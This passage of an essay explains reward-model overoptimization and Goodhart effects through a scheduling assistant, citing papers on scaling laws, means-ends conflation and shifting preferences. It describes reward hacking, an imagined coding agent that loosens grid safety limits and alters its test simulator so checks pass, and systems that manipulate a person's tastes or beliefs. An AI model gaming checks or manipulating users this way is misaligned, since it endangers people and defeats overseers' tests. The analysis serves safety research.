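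If the condition on the variances fails, a higher score can mean a lower expected true value. For normal variables, the expected change in true value per point of score is the covariance of true value and score divided by the variance of the score. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, errors have a variance of 4, and the covariance between them is −1.5. Each extra point of score then lowers the expected true value by 0.25. But the scores of a value model this bad would correlate negatively with Ana's ratings from the start, so an ordinary test should catch it.

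Their heavy-tailed example is harder to detect. Its errors follow a power law and tend to be largest where the true value is lowest. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value falls to its minimum rather than to the average. In one setting, raising the threshold tenfold eventually makes the expected true value a hundred times smaller. Lighter power-law tails make the fall faster here, because a given large error then indicates a lower true value. One would expect the opposite from the independent case. The example shows only that this can happen. Whether the largest errors in a real value model fall on the worst options is an empirical question.

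### Divergence

To compare ways of optimising, researchers measure how far an agent has moved from its starting point. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's policy π and a reference policy π₀, often the policy before optimisation. For a single decision, this is the sum over actions of π(a) × log(π(a)/π₀(a)), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Taking the best of n samples from the reference policy gives a divergence from that policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.40 nats for the best of ten and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Divergence averages the logarithm of the change in each situation's frequency over everything the agent does, so a large change to a rare event may hardly affect it. The coverage ratio instead measures how much more common the most amplified situation has become.

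Kwa and colleagues show that when r̂'s errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by seeking them out while diverging very little from the reference policy. Suppose the chance that r̂ overrates an evening by more than t is 1/t², so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million evenings. A policy that seeks out such an evening one time in a thousand, and otherwise follows the reference policy, raises its average score by at least 1 point. It makes these evenings 1,000 times as common, yet its divergence is only about 0.006 nats. A policy that instead seeks out errors above a million, one time in a million, also gains at least 1 point, with a divergence of about 0.000013 nats. Raising the threshold further can make the divergence needed for this gain arbitrarily small. By contrast, if the score is normally distributed, raising its average by one standard deviation takes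 at least 0.5 nats.

When scores have heavy tails, a limit on divergence therefore cannot by itself guarantee a good outcome. A policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its true value stays at the level of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but training might not find them, and they say that light-tailed or bounded scores prevent the problem. Ana's scores lie between 0 and 1, so no single error can be enormous. The nearest equivalent is the overrated party that makes up 0.1% of the data, because its error is rare and as large as the scale allows.

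Scores from existing value models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a chatbot were approximately normal, though scores for random strings of symbols were more ambiguous. When they searched for texts with exceptionally high scores, the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chatbot was so unlikely to write this text that using it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chatbot's original behaviour, and would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results are less reassuring about the errors than about the scores. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the more favourable theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, which the researchers doubt is true in practice.

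### The geometry of a turning point

Optimisation can do harm even without heavy tails. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how true value can rise and then fall even when every score is modest. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. A policy's total score is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the score for that action in that situation. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. The value model and the true value each correspond to a direction in this space.

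Suppose Ana's evenings are all alike and she can go to choir practice, go to a party or stay in.

| | Choir practice | Party | Night in |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Score under r̂ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |

The assistant starts by choosing choir practice, parties and nights in equally often, which gives Ana 0.33 an evening. It then gradually changes the frequencies in whatever direction raises the score fastest. At first, choir practice and parties both replace nights in. When no nights in are left, Ana is at choir practice on 46% of evenings and at parties on 54%, and gets 0.48 an evening.

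At that point the assistant has reached the edge of what is possible and can raise the score further only by replacing choir practice with parties. Each swap raises that night's score under r̂ by 0.10 and lowers its value to Ana by 0.60. Optimisation ends with a party every night, worth 0.20 to her, which is less than she had at the start. The average score rose from 0.43 to 0.65 while the two directions roughly agreed, and all of the harm to Ana came as it rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

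The initial angle between the two directions is about 54 degrees. As long as this angle is below 90 degrees, the first stretch of optimisation from the interior raises the true value. But the path has to bend at each edge, and the new direction may lower the true value. This is less likely when the initial angle is smaller. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the score rises less per unit of distance as the path continues, which makes a harmful turn more likely the longer optimisation goes on.

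They tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly connected situations, with randomly generated true and learned rewards. The true value fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real value models. But the experiments show that the fall can happen without neural networks or rare situations. The effect was milder for agents that place little weight on later rewards.

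### Scaling laws for reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall systematically in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

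They optimised in two ways, by taking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true value was close to:

- d(α − βd) for the best of n answers;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

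They attribute α partly to the kind of selection effect in the best-of-ten example, which reduces the gain but never reverses it, and β mostly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the scores become unreliable. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

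The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. The win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. When the limit on divergence was loose, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

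#### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. An agent that has M comparisons to learn from, and stays within a divergence of K, can then gain at most

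σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two separate limits produce this formula. The first part of the proof is about the divergence. The reference policy contains no information about true values, and moving K nats away from it can raise the average of a normally distributed value by at most σ√(2K). The second part is about the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the agent has no information about any others. It can do no better than find the best of the 2pM or so suitable responses in the data, and the highest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N). Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound, including some with noisy comparisons.

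Adding comparisons therefore raises the bound very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. The formula also suggests that the divergence limit should grow with the logarithm of M, since a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one makes errors more likely.

The experiment used scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true values. The researchers fitted value models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested these models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either by taking the best of n responses or by reweighting all responses in favour of high scores. For each value model, they recorded the largest gain in true value at any level of optimisation and checked how this peak depended on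 M. The table shows the share of the variation that different formulas explained with best-of-n.

| Value model | Comparisons | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Across all settings, the proposed formula explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation with exact comparisons and 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy ones, in which about a third of the labels had changed. The evidence clearly rules out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M. It is weaker on whether the gain follows log M or √(log M), because the two curves look similar over the range tested. As M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M only roughly doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. For the smallest value model, the difference in fit between the two wasn't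 statistically significant.

The theory is also better at explaining why true value stops rising than why it falls. In the constructed cases that come close to the bound, the value model scores each response at its expected true value given the data. Optimising these scores harder can stop increasing true value, but it can't reduce it on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from value models that generalise wrongly to unseen responses, which the theoretical model leaves out.

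A developer also can't use the formula alone to work out exactly where to stop. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the true values, which nobody has for Ana. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the point at which optimisation turns harmful cannot be located in advance, and calls for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI for that reason. Aouad and colleagues' newer result doesn't really contradict this, because it describes how a sensible limit should change with the amount of data. A developer would still need to know p and the unknown constants to calculate the limit itself.

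#### A training run in which only the score improved

Aouad and colleagues chose among finished responses without training a policy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion parameters to give better answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Its reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Over 476 training steps, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true score, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed close to zero.

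The model answered 50% of 320 test questions correctly before training and only 7.2% afterwards. The true score stayed nearly flat because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. Longer answers earned more reward, so the model filled the 256 tokens (pieces of words) it was allowed, and the final line with its answer usually got cut off. It gave a usable answer to 10.9% of the questions, down from 90.0% before training. Most of those answers were correct, so the model may not have lost much legal ability.

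Sahoo and Shenk wrote this reward by hand, and it didn't depend on whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a *learned* value model would fail this way. But anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress, just as Ana's assistant would forecast an excellent year.

### Divergence over a long sequence

The scaling laws concern single responses, but Ana's assistant makes a new decision every evening, and divergence adds up over a sequence. The total for a run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, in the situations that the new policy brings about. This holds if the world reacts to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Reported figures may be averages rather than totals. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, define a policy's divergence as an average over the situations in a run, so the total for a run of 1,000 steps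 is 1,000 times that average.

Suppose the reference policy tosses a coin every evening to decide between a party and a night in, while the assistant chooses the party with a probability of 57%. The divergence is about 0.01 nats an evening, too small for anyone to notice in a week. Over 1,000 evenings it adds up to 10 nats, which is about as much selection as taking the best of 60,000 samples. The assistant books 570 parties on average, and a coin would produce at least that many in fewer than one in 100,000 runs of 1,000 evenings.

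No experiment described here tests whether the assistant has over-optimised as much as a language model that picks the best of 60,000 answers. Saying that it has would mean extrapolating from studies of single responses. A response is itself a sequence of words, which supports the comparison, but a reward model usually scores the whole response once, while r̂ gives a score for every evening.

In the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, the harmful term takes away a share βd/α of the gain. This share is about 32 times as large when the formula is applied to the whole run, where d is 3.16, as when it is applied to a single evening, where d is 0.1 (the square root of 0.01). The figure for one evening is the better guide if r̂ makes unrelated errors each time and evenings don't affect one another. The harm then grows in proportion to T, as in the best-of-ten example. The figure for the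 run is more relevant if the errors depend on what has built up over many evenings. By the 570th party, Ana may be exhausted and out of touch with her old friends, a situation that the reference policy would almost never have produced and on which r̂ has no data.

An assistant that takes the best of ten activities every evening moves much further than this. Its divergence grows by 1.40 nats an evening and reaches 512 nats after a year. Reaching the same divergence by picking the best of many randomly generated years would require a number of samples with more than 200 digits. Even at this divergence, Ana gets 397 points more than she would from average activities if the errors are normal and independent. The benefit of good choices needn't level off over the year, despite the square root in the formula from Aouad and colleagues. The standard deviation of the year's total is 19.1, so the bound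 is 19.1 × √(2 × 512), or about 611 points, compared with 562 for an assistant with perfect knowledge. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of evenings.

The amount of data needed may be a more serious problem. If a value model scored only complete runs, and the value of one run gave no information about another, the limit of log(1 + 2pM) would apply to the whole sequence. Using 10 nats would then take on the order of e¹⁰, or 22,000, comparisons, ignoring p and the constants. At the same 0.01 nats per step, a run twice as long would use 20 nats and need e²⁰, or about 485 million. Scoring evenings separately avoids this growth because one comparison between a walk and a film can inform hundreds of later decisions, but if that comparison is misleading, the assistant can repeat the mistake in all of them.

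## Can a slightly wrong value model produce the worst possible outcome?

A slightly wrong value model can produce the worst possible outcome in a world where good results are rare and a step towards them is easy to repeat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for a world with only three situations. In a second paper, the same researchers use much stronger assumptions to make the wider claim that almost any fixed objective leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough.

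### Rehearsals without a concert

Marklund and colleagues call their three situations the common state, the instrumental goal (a means) and the terminal goal (an end). For Ana, these could be an ordinary evening, a tiring dress rehearsal and a concert. In this example an ordinary evening is truly worth 0, a rehearsal −1 and a concert 20. Every evening the assistant chooses between two actions, "move" and "stay":

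- From an ordinary evening, moving leads to a rehearsal with a probability of 0.01, perhaps because the choir needs an invitation to perform. Otherwise the next evening is ordinary too, as it is if the assistant stays.
- From a rehearsal, moving leads to the concert the next evening, and staying leads to another rehearsal.
- After a concert, the next evening is always ordinary.

The best policy always moves. Under this policy, a full cycle takes 102 evenings on average (100 ordinary ones, a rehearsal and a concert) and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 an evening.

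Suppose r̂ is right about ordinary evenings and concerts but scores a rehearsal at 1, a twentieth of the score for a concert. Under r̂, the full cycle earns 21 points in 102 evenings, or 0.21 an evening, while rehearsing every night earns 1 an evening. The assistant therefore accepts the first invitation and postpones the concert forever. Ana gets −1 an evening, the lowest average any policy could give her.

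| | Ordinary evening | Rehearsal | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Score under r̂ | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Long-run value, compared with an ordinary evening | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Share of evenings, best policy | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of evenings in the long run, assistant | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The theorem concerns endless sequences. If the assistant knew that its job ended after 365 evenings, it would hold the concert on the last evening, because it could then collect the points for both the rehearsals and the concert. With the first rehearsal on evening 101, Ana would rehearse 264 times and finish the year on −244.

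The harm appears suddenly when r̂'s score for a rehearsal passes 0.198. Below that score, the full cycle still has the highest average and Ana loses nothing. Just above it, she gets the worst possible average. The true and learned scores are only about 5 degrees apart here by the geometric measure of Karwowski and colleagues, compared with 54 degrees in the earlier example with too many parties. Such a small angle is enough because concerts can never take up more than 1% of evenings. This makes the set of possible policies very flat, so a slight tilt in the scores moves the optimum from one corner to another.

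### How slight is slight?

The rehearsal has a low true value (−1) but a high long-run value (18.6), because reaching it saves Ana an expected wait of 100 evenings, each worth 0.186 on average. In Marklund and colleagues' sense, a value model *conflates* the two if its scores are a mixture of them, possibly rescaled or shifted by a constant. If long-run value makes up 10% of the mixture, the rehearsal scores 0.96 (0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 18.6), almost the same as in the example.

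Their first theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with the worst average if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. The table gives the smallest harmful share of long-run value in three versions of Ana's choir.

| True value of a concert | Chance of an invitation each evening | Best average | Smallest harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
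| 20 | 1% | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.2% |

These figures come from the exact condition for the agent to stay at the means, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give in an earlier, longer version of the paper. The general proof uses a stricter condition, which for a 10% mixture requires a concert to be worth more than 900.

Giving credit for a means can be harmless. Engineers often do it to help agents learn faster, and Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do it without changing which policy is best. The credit has to depend on progress, so that an agent gains it on reaching the means and loses it on leaving. An assistant would then gain nothing extra by holding a second rehearsal. The r̂ in the example instead gives credit for every evening spent at the means, so the assistant can keep collecting it indefinitely.

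### How preference learning confuses means with ends

If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream, her choice alone doesn't show whether she prefers the taste or dislikes it but wants to stay healthy. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of a robot that should reach the corner of a grid. The only reward is in the corner, so two short clips that both end elsewhere have equal scores, but people would still choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the corner.

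The standard method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people go by the total score of what each clip shows. Marklund and colleagues prove that it then learns long-run value instead of true value, under these assumptions:

- Each comparison is between two single steps from the same situation, and the comparisons together link all the situations.
- The person goes by the true value of what she sees plus the long-run value of the situation it leads to. Her choices are noisy, and the chance of each follows a logistic curve.
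- There is unlimited data, and the value model can give each situation any score.

Both steps start from the same situation, so its value cancels out, and her choices depend only on the difference in long-run value between the situations that follow. The learning method models these choices using differences in score, so the scores that fit best are the long-run values themselves, up to a constant.

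In the choir example, r̂ would be 18.6 points higher for a rehearsal than for an ordinary evening. Marklund and colleagues show that an agent maximising such scores ends up with −1 an evening whenever the value of the end is even slightly greater than the loss from the means. With a 1% chance of an invitation, this happens for any concert worth more than 1.01.

No real dataset could measure a difference of 18.6 exactly, because the logistic curve implies that Ana would then choose the ordinary evening only about once in 120 million comparisons. But the estimate needn't be exact, since any score for the rehearsal above roughly 0.2 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of true and long-run value, which can be just as harmful, though they don't prove how large the long-run share would be.

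The long-run values in the proof are based on the assistant following the best policy afterward. Ana likes the rehearsal because she expects a concert the next day, but the assistant uses her approval to justify a policy under which the concert never happens.

#### Reactions that express anticipation

The theorem is about choices between clips, but a value model fitted to Ana's facial expressions could have the same error if they partly reflect what she is looking forward to. The loss from anticipating the Sunday dinner was limited because she could look forward to it only if it was coming. The loss has no such limit if an assistant can postpone the concert indefinitely while a fixed r̂ keeps assigning value to the rehearsal.

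If Ana's face shows her prospects, every rehearsal looks good. But if it shows a *change* in her prospects, she should look disappointed when she learns that tomorrow will bring another rehearsal and no concert. In the example, staying at the rehearsal is 1.19 points worse than moving on to the concert, and a value model that learned this difference would choose correctly. However, her disappointment, like her surprise at familiar activities, might fade once she stopped expecting the concert.

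Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar distinction in work by W. Bradley Knox and others. Scores that measure exactly how much worse each action is than the best one leave the best policy unchanged, but agents trained on approximate versions did poorly in experiments.

#### Agents that stop at the means

Ibarz and colleagues' game-playing agents provide some evidence that this happens with learned scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and a video of the run shows the learned score rising as it climbed. Reaching the goal would have ended its chance to earn more, but it could stay on the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent walked back and forth under a suspect's window without catching him. Marklund and colleagues think some of its behaviour had a different cause, since it also seemed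 to earn credit for jumping at the suspect and missing.

They also describe an imagined AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves asking patients to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. A value model fitted to choices between therapy transcripts may reward every short success. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist scores highest by arranging one-minute successes for years. A company that noticed this could correct the score, but the system might then stop at a later step in the treatment.

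The paper gives two conditions that make a task sensitive to this confusion. States with high reward must be hard to visit often, and some states that are easy to visit often must have high long-run value but a reward well below average. The paper's theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the researchers acknowledge that an exact mixture of true and long-run value is unlikely in practice. Most of Ana's evenings don't meet the first condition, because she can go to choir practice regularly and enjoy it each time.

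### Why the 2εT bound still holds

The bound applies to the choir example because the assistant maximises the total score. The largest error, ε, is 2 points, the difference between scores of 1 and −1 for a rehearsal. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 4 points an evening, and Ana loses 1.19.

The assistant chooses between averages, so an error of 2 should be compared with the difference between them rather than with the concert's value of 20. The best average is only 0.19, and the worst is 1.19 lower, so an error of 2 is large enough to reverse their order. The smallest error that does so is about 1.20.

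If we rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, the error becomes 0.095 and the best policy averages only 0.056 an evening. Over 365 evenings at these averages, Ana loses about 21 points. These are all the points she could have had, but the loss is well below the 70 points that the bound allows.

Regret also grows only in proportion to T, so the error doesn't compound in the strict sense. A test that reports errors as a share of the full range of scores would make r̂ look fairly accurate. When rewards are rare, developers would do better to compare the error with the gap between the best and worst averages they think a policy could achieve.

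### From one example to a general claim

The choir example depends on a particular mistake, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will find some disastrous mistake in almost any objective. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. An outcome may be a whole history, so the total of r̂ over Ana's evenings can be consequentialist, but the objective of imitating people's actions is not.

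One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could forbid both tricks, but the researchers argue there are too many others to list in advance.

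The formal argument has four premises:

1. The designers fix r̂ before the agent learns how its environment works.
2. The agent then learns how its environment works and carries out the policy with the highest expected score.
3. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of the designers' values is harmless, whereas a capable agent pursuing a random objective does much worse. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.
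4. Knowing which outcomes are possible gives no clue about which are good. In the basic version, knowing the value of one outcome also says nothing about the value of any other.

The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two baselines in premise 3. It then asks how many bits of information r̂ must contain about the designers' values for the agent to stay above the threshold on average. The answer is at least

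(1/p) × D,

where p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the threshold and the random-objective baseline, with an allowance for how much results vary around that baseline.

#### Why the information multiplies

In a simplified version of the proof, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and one in a thousand is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designers don't know which, so their objective must tend to score a safe outcome highest in every group. Getting a safe outcome half the time takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits in all.

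A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons. With a trillion groups, they would need about half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues compare the requirement to a contingency plan, which has to list many safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

Their own estimate for a coding agent is far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This seems to overstate what the theorem requires, because identifying some safe outcome takes much less information than fully describing one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long its full description is. Their estimate would therefore be right only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

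#### Limited capability

The same paper proves that an agent can do better than a harmless, uninformed policy if its capability is limited. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without any information. It then trades a higher score under r̂ against divergence from this starting point, with a number λ setting how much the score counts. Under what the researchers call Goldilocks' law, some r̂ and some λ above zero give a better expected result than the starting point, however few bits the designers can supply.

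Suppose about half the available plans for Ana's year are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, and r̂ scores them all correctly. One plan in a million is worth 0, but r̂ scores it at 1.

| λ | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 40 | 95% | 0.03 |

At first, the agent mostly shifts from plans worth 0.4 to plans worth 0.6. As λ grows, the disastrous plan's higher score eventually outweighs its rarity.

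The proof works for a similar reason. It constructs an r̂ from a small component of the true value plus unrelated noise. The noise is as likely to help as to harm, so under very weak optimisation the true-value component determines the average effect. This only requires that some of the starting policies are truly better than others. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee a gain for every r̂ designers might produce.

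### Testing the premises

I had found no published reply to the catastrophe paper by October 2026, so the objections below are my own except where I cite a source.

#### A fixed objective

Marklund and colleagues would prefer to drop the first premise. They suggest that an agent could keep updating its objective as it acts, ask the designers about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its environment what they want. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie uncertain about the king's values could have asked whether he meant food as well. The theorem is therefore a reason for designers to avoid freezing an objective, but it doesn't show that every objective is dangerous. An assistant that uses Ana's r̂ for a year without asking her anything does meet the first premise.

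#### Near-perfect optimisation

The second premise describes an ideal agent, but developers usually stop training early, or penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version, and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether systems trained this way behave as if they were pursuing a consequentialist objective.

Stopping at the means requires much less ability. The assistant only has to discover that another rehearsal scores higher than an ordinary evening. The Atari agent on the ladder stopped at the means even though it was far from a perfect optimiser. Limited ability therefore protects less against a mistake that is easy to find and repeat than against one hidden among millions of plans.

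#### A world where most optimised outcomes are bad

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the agent can do. Ana's assistant chooses from five activities. If it maximised a random score, it would send her to an arbitrary activity, and on average she would do as well as under an arbitrary timetable. The two baselines are then equal, so no outcome is catastrophic in the paper's sense, although she could still have a miserable year. The premise is much more plausible for an agent that can rewrite a power grid's software, and more plausible still for a superintelligence.

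The fourth premise is the weakest in its basic form, since people constantly infer the value of one outcome from another. The paper therefore includes a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into kinds. All outcomes of one kind have the same value, which has no connection to the values of other kinds. The requirement then depends on how attainable a whole kind is. The researchers argue that this may hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

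That argument is doubtful for broad kinds. Each exact sequence of 365 evenings may be unlikely to be attainable, but some year with regular singing almost always is. If such years formed a single kind that was attainable 90% of the time, the bound in the example above would fall from 4 million bits to about 4. This wouldn't prove that 4 bits are enough, because a lower bound only rules out smaller amounts. A defender could also reply that years with regular singing differ greatly in value, since Ana might be lonely or ill in some of them. The disagreement is then about how finely one must divide outcomes before those of the same kind are about equally good. Yudkowsky's view that human values are very complicated implies extremely fine divisions, and the theorem assumes such divisions without showing that they are necessary.

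By the third premise, an agent that ignored r̂ and followed an uninformed policy would avoid catastrophe. A capable agent that knew this could reject its best plan when the plan looked worse than leaving things alone. The agent in the theorem can't do this, because r̂ scores only outcomes and the designers fixed it without knowing which outcome inaction would lead to. The result is therefore a stronger argument against maximising a fixed score for outcomes than against capable agents in general. Penalising departures from a harmless policy, as in the limited-capability theorem, is one way to give the agent the missing information.

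## What happens when the agent's decisions change the person's feelings?

So far, r has been a fixed function. Ana could get tired or fall out with her friends, but the right score for a given activity in a given situation stayed the same. A year with the assistant may also change Ana herself. Her situations then become less like the recorded evenings, and the right score for each situation changes too. A value model that was perfect in January can be wrong by June even though nobody has altered it.

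In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have usually kept the problem manageable by assuming that a person's reward function is stable, set in advance and unaffected by the AI. They argue that human preferences are none of these things, and that the subject has had surprisingly little empirical study.

### Getting used to things, acquiring tastes and becoming easier to please

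Ana may get used to an activity. Suppose choir practice starts out worth 0.80 to her and that value falls by 0.001 with every practice, while the cinema stays at 0.60. After 200 practices she would be better off at the cinema. An assistant whose r̂ stays at 0.80 keeps sending her to the choir, and she loses about 14 points over one year and 141 over two. Doubling the horizon multiplies her loss by about ten, so the errors compound in the strict sense, although r̂ was exactly right on the first evening. The 2εT bound still holds, but only because ε, the largest error, grows with every practice.

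Developers can fix this fairly easily by counting past practices as part of the situation. Then r is a fixed function again, and r̂ can learn it. Ana would also agree, in both January and December, that the three-hundredth practice is worth less than the first.

A person's earlier and later reactions to the same event may differ if her tastes have moved towards what the assistant gives her. After months of loud parties arranged by the assistant, she may be bored by a quiet dinner that she would have loved before. If developers treated her tastes as part of the situation, the assistant could predict both reactions. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that this doesn't settle which reaction should count.

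The assistant may also benefit from changing Ana. If its score comes from her reactions, it scores higher when she is delighted by everything than when she has high standards. Lowering her standards is then one way to raise the total, and an optimiser that can find this strategy will use it. Any policy can make her bored with the choir or newly fond of parties as a side effect, but here the optimisation favours the change itself.

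### A bias that comes to look correct

Suppose quiet evenings are initially worth 0.02 more to Ana than exciting ones. Her face is livelier at a party than when she is reading, so r̂ overrates exciting evenings by 0.03 and puts them 0.01 ahead. The assistant therefore books an exciting evening every night. Suppose also that each month of exciting evenings shifts her tastes by 0.01 towards excitement, and each month of quiet evenings shifts them by 0.01 towards quiet. The table shows how much more an exciting evening is worth to her than a quiet one.

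| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the biased r̂ | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| With an accurate r̂ | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

After three months, the true difference has reached the 0.01 that r̂ wrongly gave at the start. If a cancelled train keeps Ana at home one evening, she looks bored, as r̂ predicts. Developers who tested r̂ then would find no error, and refitting it to her latest reactions would probably put exciting evenings even further ahead. By the end of the year, an initial error of 0.03 has changed her tastes by 0.24.

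The usual remedy for unfamiliar situations is to collect feedback on the evenings the assistant brings about. Here that feedback would strengthen the bias, because it comes from a person whose feelings the assistant has already changed. The coverage ratio is also little help in detecting the problem, because if half the recorded evenings were exciting, the assistant has only about doubled their share.

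It is also unclear whether the bias left Ana worse off. By the tastes she had at the start, the year was 7.3 points worse than the same year with quiet evenings. By the tastes she had at the start of each month, it was about 12.8 points better, and by her final tastes it was 36.5 points better. Regret has no definite size or sign until someone decides which of these tastes to measure it by. The same numbers could come from a year in which a woman reluctantly joins a choir and comes to love it, and most people would call that a good year.

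### Which Ana should the assistant serve?

The standard model of sequential decisions has situations, actions, probabilities for the next situation and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and θ, and each θ has its own reward function, r_θ. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

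In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the theories at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer who scores them at +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would always want to see it.

#### Present preferences

One standard scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Showing Bob the theories then loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 points each time after. If the system has at least three steps, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think this standard most closely matches recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time.

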